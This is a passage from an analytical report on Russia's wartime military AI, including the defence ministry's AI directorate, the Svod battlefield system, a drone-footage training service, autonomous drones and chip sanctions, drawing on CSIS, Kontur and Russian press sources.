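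Russian officers disagreed about where the technology was heading. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021) found a widespread view that an operator must stay involved in the decision, for both military and ethical reasons, but also predictions that full autonomy was inevitable. The war has made the question more practical. In February 2025, First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said that the industry was already building neural networks into equipment, partly for "the prompt destruction of the target" (TASS, *AI already being integrated into Russian equipment*, 2025).

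A person can still give the order in such a system. Osadchuk's rule is harder to apply when jamming cuts a drone's radio link on the way to an attack. The rule holds if the operator has already chosen a particular tank and the software only follows it. If the operator has chosen only an area and the software picks the tank, an official could still say that a human decided to use the weapon, but the machine would have chosen the target.

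## How much of Russia's wartime military AI comes through the directorate?

Published accounts link very little of Russia's wartime military AI to the directorate. A deputy minister for digital development publicly represents the ministry's main AI programmes of 2025 and 2026, and companies and volunteers created many of the drones and much of the software that troops use. Before the war, foreign specialists looked for Russian military AI mostly in the state research system that the directorate coordinates.

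### What analysts expected

In October 2020 an interview on the American news site Mind Matters described ERA as the newly designated focal point for Russian military AI. Chatham House warned governments in 2021 not to discount Russia's potential in emerging technology, which Western observers generally doubted. CNA's 2021 study for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center found that Russia's leaders saw the ability to innovate as a mark of a great power and as essential to defence.

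In 2023, Zysk described a hybrid model in which the state directs and pays for most defence innovation but brings in civilian researchers. She listed old problems that held it back, including corruption, bureaucracy, poor education and weak protection for inventors' rights. The war had added unpredictable funding, an exodus of skilled people and the loss of foreign technology. Zysk doubted that Russia could adopt military AI widely in the short or medium term, but did not think its ambitions could be dismissed. As late as May 2024, CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* reported that it was often difficult to tell whether the ministry had really used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine.

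Doubts about adoption now look overstated, at least for drones. According to TASS, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in December 2025 that deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year and would grow exponentially in 2026. He has an interest in claiming progress, but Ukrainian specialists have also found AI hardware in drones they recovered. Doubts about the state-led model look better founded, because much of the progress began outside that model.

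### Belousov's priorities

Belousov told war correspondents in June 2026 that AI was one of the ministry's priority projects, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). He said drones used it mainly to recognise and lock on to targets and to navigate, and that the ministry was also working on AI for air defence. He added that "this", which could mean the air-defence work or military AI as a whole, was one of seven projects due by the end of the year.

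Belousov had spent the previous year collecting the data such systems need. Kateryna Bondar describes this in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the first of two reports for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In mid-2025, according to the report, Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflicted on Ukrainian forces. By late August, staff of the Center force grouping could show him software that automatically gathered and analysed drone operators' reports. A personal number links each operator to his footage, so he cannot inflate his results and instructors can follow his progress. The footage also goes into datasets for training AI. The report relies partly on a ministry video that Bondar thinks was probably propaganda.

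In September 2025 the ministry convened a technical council to plan a unified system for managing drone missions. Senior officers, research institutes, manufacturers and combat units took part. CSIS does not mention the directorate attending, though it may well have sent someone.

### Svod

Svod is the ministry's set of linked digital services that give troops a shared picture of the battlefield. Units can use it to exchange target data, and it carries information on aircraft, electronic warfare and engineering conditions such as obstacles. The idea has Putin's support. Zysk reports that he wanted every soldier to have access to information from drones in the near future.

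Belousov announced Svod in August 2025, and the ministry tried it first in the Center grouping. That December he ordered its introduction in all the groupings by September 2026. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy minister who oversees digital and technological development, told the newspaper Kommersant (2026) on 24 November that the ministry had met the deadline. He said all six groupings were using Svod's services in September "to one extent or another". A grouping could meet that standard with a few units using one service. Shcherbinin also said the ministry still had to add users, connect more services and train instructors.

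He also insisted that Svod is not an automated command system. Russian military theorists use that term for a network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons, and automates much of the work between detecting a target and attacking it. Svod supplies information that both commanders and ordinary soldiers can use. The two do differ, but describing Svod this way also lowers the standard for its success. Russia has worked on automated command since the early 2000s. According to CSIS, an earlier tactical system, which had reached production by 2018, had unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming. CSIS could not establish whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of such projects.

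Each grouping has a support centre that passes soldiers' complaints and requests to the developers, who issue updates for everyone. Shcherbinin did not name the developers when he described this arrangement, and CSIS does not connect Svod with the directorate.

### The drone-data service

On 12 October 2026 the ministry announced a service that gives drone developers access to combat footage for training AI. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reported that more than 40 organisations had already connected to it. They can use an archive of prepared videos showing the results of attacks by FPV drones, which a pilot flies using a live camera feed, and by other multi-rotor and fixed-wing drones.

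To train a model to recognise targets, developers need images in which someone has marked and labelled each object, for example as a "tank" or "truck". The model predicts the labels, and the training software adjusts it when a prediction is wrong. After many examples, the model can recognise similar objects in footage it was not trained on.

Companies cannot simply combine their data if one puts all armoured vehicles in a single category and another separates tanks from troop carriers. The ministry's specialists therefore created a single classifier, a common scheme for labelling what appears in the footage. This should save developers from relabelling one another's material and make competing models easier to compare.

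The archive probably builds on the database Belousov ordered in 2025, though the announcement does not confirm this. Combat footage is valuable because it shows real vehicles in real weather, but it mostly shows targets that a drone operator had already found. A model trained only on such footage may do badly with well-hidden or civilian vehicles. Neither the number of connected organisations nor the directorate's number of partners measures results.

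Running this service would fit the directorate's coordinating role. The announcement credits only the ministry's "specialists", so the directorate may have helped, but there is no evidence that it did.

### Combat trials and office software

Shcherbinin said on 24 November that some AI for analysing the battlefield was in combat trials. Kommersant explained that this kind of software combines information from sensors, satellites and open sources into a constantly updated model. It identifies objects and the connections between them, then recommends targets. It can also suggest which available weapon to use, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin cited products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril as examples.

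In RIA Novosti's report of the same remarks, the AI makes it possible to take decisions on the battlefield. Kommersant's more detailed account describes AI that makes recommendations, which would leave the decision to an officer. Neither report names the systems on trial or the units using them, or gives any results.

The ministry can also try AI tools that its rules do not yet allow for general use, in what it calls a "military-technical experiment". Shcherbinin told Kommersant that the ministry limits the number of users or gives them a separate part of the network, checks whether the tool works and what risks it brings, and then sets requirements for wider use. The AI department had planned a different route, which ended in trials at ERA.

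Some of the AI in use is for paperwork. Khomyakov (2026), in *AI, SVOD and Cybersecurity*, reports that more than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies have access to a reference system based on a large language model, and that a second platform, in which several AI agents can work on documents, has more than 1,400 users. The second total may be higher, because Zvezda (2026) quotes Shcherbinin as saying that 1,400 people used the platform in a single day. CSIS had described the Russian military's text-processing AI as being at an early research stage, with no certified tools in use. The ministry has evidently progressed since then, at least in its offices. That could matter to commanders too, because documents take up more than 55 percent of their time when they plan and run operations, according to an analysis cited by CSIS.

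Shcherbinin is responsible for "technological development", which overlaps with the directorate's work, so the directorate could report to him. Krivoruchko, who is responsible for advanced weapons, still seems more likely. The ministry presents these AI projects as part of a ten-year digital plan. Khomyakov writes that the ministry has appointed several dozen officers to oversee the digital transformation, but his article does not mention the directorate.

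### Companies that sell to both markets

Bondar's second report, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), finds that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies with both civilian and military customers. These companies can draw on larger and more varied datasets than purely military developers, test their software in everyday operations, and retrain it as they go.

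Two drone makers illustrate the difference. Kronshtadt depended on government contracts and worked with a state aviation institute. It had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it ever fielded one. By August 2025, industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. ZALA Aero, which has links to the arms maker Kalashnikov, makes the Lancet attack drone as well as civilian drones that inspect energy facilities and spot fires. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI aid called "Ira" for the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, the image-analysis software in ZALA's civilian drones. The match rests mainly on the name, but it is plausible because both uses involve finding objects in live video.

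Kalashnikov was also one of ERA's listed partners, so some of the directorate's work could have reached ZALA that way. CSIS reports no such connection.

CSIS compares only four cases, using published documents, company statements, Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Such sources contain more information about a company that advertises to civilian customers than about a secret laboratory. The finding is therefore good evidence that companies like ZALA have done well, but weaker evidence that purely military developers have done badly.

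### Volunteers and drone units

Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya attack drones in garages. The drone reached the front by May 2024, and the state later paid to expand production. The first version cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, and in September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Once an operator has locked on to a target, Molniya's software can follow it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software tracks contrast and movement without identifying the type of vehicle, so it is simple enough for a cheap drone.

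Glaz/Groza, a widely used software package whose developer is unknown, may have a similar history. A drone operator marks a target with one click in Glaz, which works out the coordinates. Groza then calculates how the artillery should aim. According to CSIS, this cuts the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

The ministry has taken over some of this work. In August 2024 it created Rubicon, a combat drone unit and training centre modelled partly on Project Archangel, a volunteer network founded in 2022. Rubicon became the flagship of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch established in 2025. That August, Archangel agreed with Kalashnikov to assess drones from independent developers and choose designs for larger production. A volunteer group and an arms company were therefore doing one of the directorate's main jobs, matching inventors with the military.

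CSIS concludes that the V2U drone is probably fully autonomous, because the examples recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication but carried an Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, published in October 2026, states that no fully autonomous Russian drones are known and lists V2U among those with some autonomous functions. CSIS has the better evidence, since nobody could have steered the recovered drones without a way to send them a signal. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, because a person could still choose the search area before launch. CSIS does not name V2U's developer, so a state programme could be behind it.

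### The presidential commission

Decisions on AI have also moved up to the presidential level. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI by Decree No. 116. Its members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. It deals with Russian language models, computing centres, electronic components and the energy supply they need. CSIS expects security institutions and companies close to the state to shape large AI projects together through the commission.

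Belousov, who ranks several levels above the head of the directorate, represents the ministry on the commission. The commission sets national priorities but does not run weapons projects, so the directorate could still carry out some of the commission's decisions. But a large AI project no longer needs the directorate to bring the military and industry together at the highest level.

### Chips and sanctions

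Kontur, a Ukrainian think tank that works on sanctions, identified 106 companies and institutions in Russia's AI industry and sorted them into six groups. They include 34 developers of AI for drones, ground robots and weapons, and 12 universities and research institutes that work on military AI. Of the 106, 38 are under no sanctions and another 27 are sanctioned by only one jurisdiction. Kontur wants more sanctions, so it has a reason to stress these gaps. Its totals for each jurisdiction are less reliable, because its chart shows 50 under Ukrainian sanctions and its text gives 58.

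Kontur lists ERA among the state funds and accelerators that put money into the industry. This is a rare recent sign that part of the directorate's network still matters to AI, although the study's summary gives no amount and does not mention the directorate.

CSIS examined the hardware using a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 foreign components recovered from Russian weapons. It selected 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US-based companies made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total. CSIS counted every processor that could in theory run AI, so some of the 705 parts may not have been used for it.

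According to Kontur, 69 percent of 174 components in the Shahed, Lancet and Orlan-10 drones were of American origin, but 67 percent of supplies went through China. China therefore matters more as a route than as a manufacturer. The route is expensive, and Kontur reports that sanctioned microelectronics cost Russia twice as much as before the war.

The shortage is worse for the powerful chips that train large models. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, an article for Eurasia Daily Monitor, the Ukrainian military analyst Sokolov looks at the Delta Sprut XL, which its Russian maker advertised in December 2025 as the country's most powerful AI platform. The datasheet lists Intel processors and room for up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, all banned from export to Russia. The company's founder admitted that "for now, we are on foreign chips". Sokolov reasonably infers that the maker relies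 on smuggling, but the datasheet does not show how many machines exist or whether the military has any. Russia hopes that by 2030 it will have mastered production of 28-nanometre chips, a technology that dates from 2011.

The warnings about imported chips were therefore right, though the shortage has limited Russia less than they implied. A drone needs only a small computer, and traders can move small commercial parts through other countries more easily than equipment for data centres. This favours the simple software that companies and volunteers have put on drones over the large command systems that state institutes have tried to build.

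### Bypassed or out of sight?

The ministry may have bypassed the directorate, which would explain its absence from these accounts. Belousov told military correspondents that he was fully satisfied with decentralised drone production, including "garage-level development and assembly". CSIS argues that the ministry's Soviet-era research institutes are good at missiles and electronic warfare but lack the people and methods for modern software. They still use paper questionnaires to find out what a new command system should do. With these institutes as partners, the directorate would struggle to keep up with volunteers who can change a program after talking to a drone crew.

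The other explanation is secrecy. Russia's ten-year armament programme is classified, and a directorate that screens new weapons would have good reason to keep quiet about its best projects. The origins of V2U and Glaz/Groza are unknown, so the state could have been involved in them. There is also slight evidence of work at ERA, which according to CSIS uses Platform-GNS, a Russian software toolkit for training image-recognition models. But the toolkit came from an aviation research centre and is free to ministry organisations, so using it does not make ERA an important developer.

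Secrecy explains the lack of published test results better than it explains why the directorate isn't named. The ministry publicised Svod, the drone-data service and the combat trials, and it could have credited the directorate without revealing how any of them work. It had publicly named the directorate's leaders as recently as 2024. But ministries often let a deputy minister take the credit for work done by offices below him, and the directorate may still handle slower research that has little to do with drones. The public evidence favours the first explanation for drone software and the new digital services, but it is too thin to favour either explanation for classified weapons.
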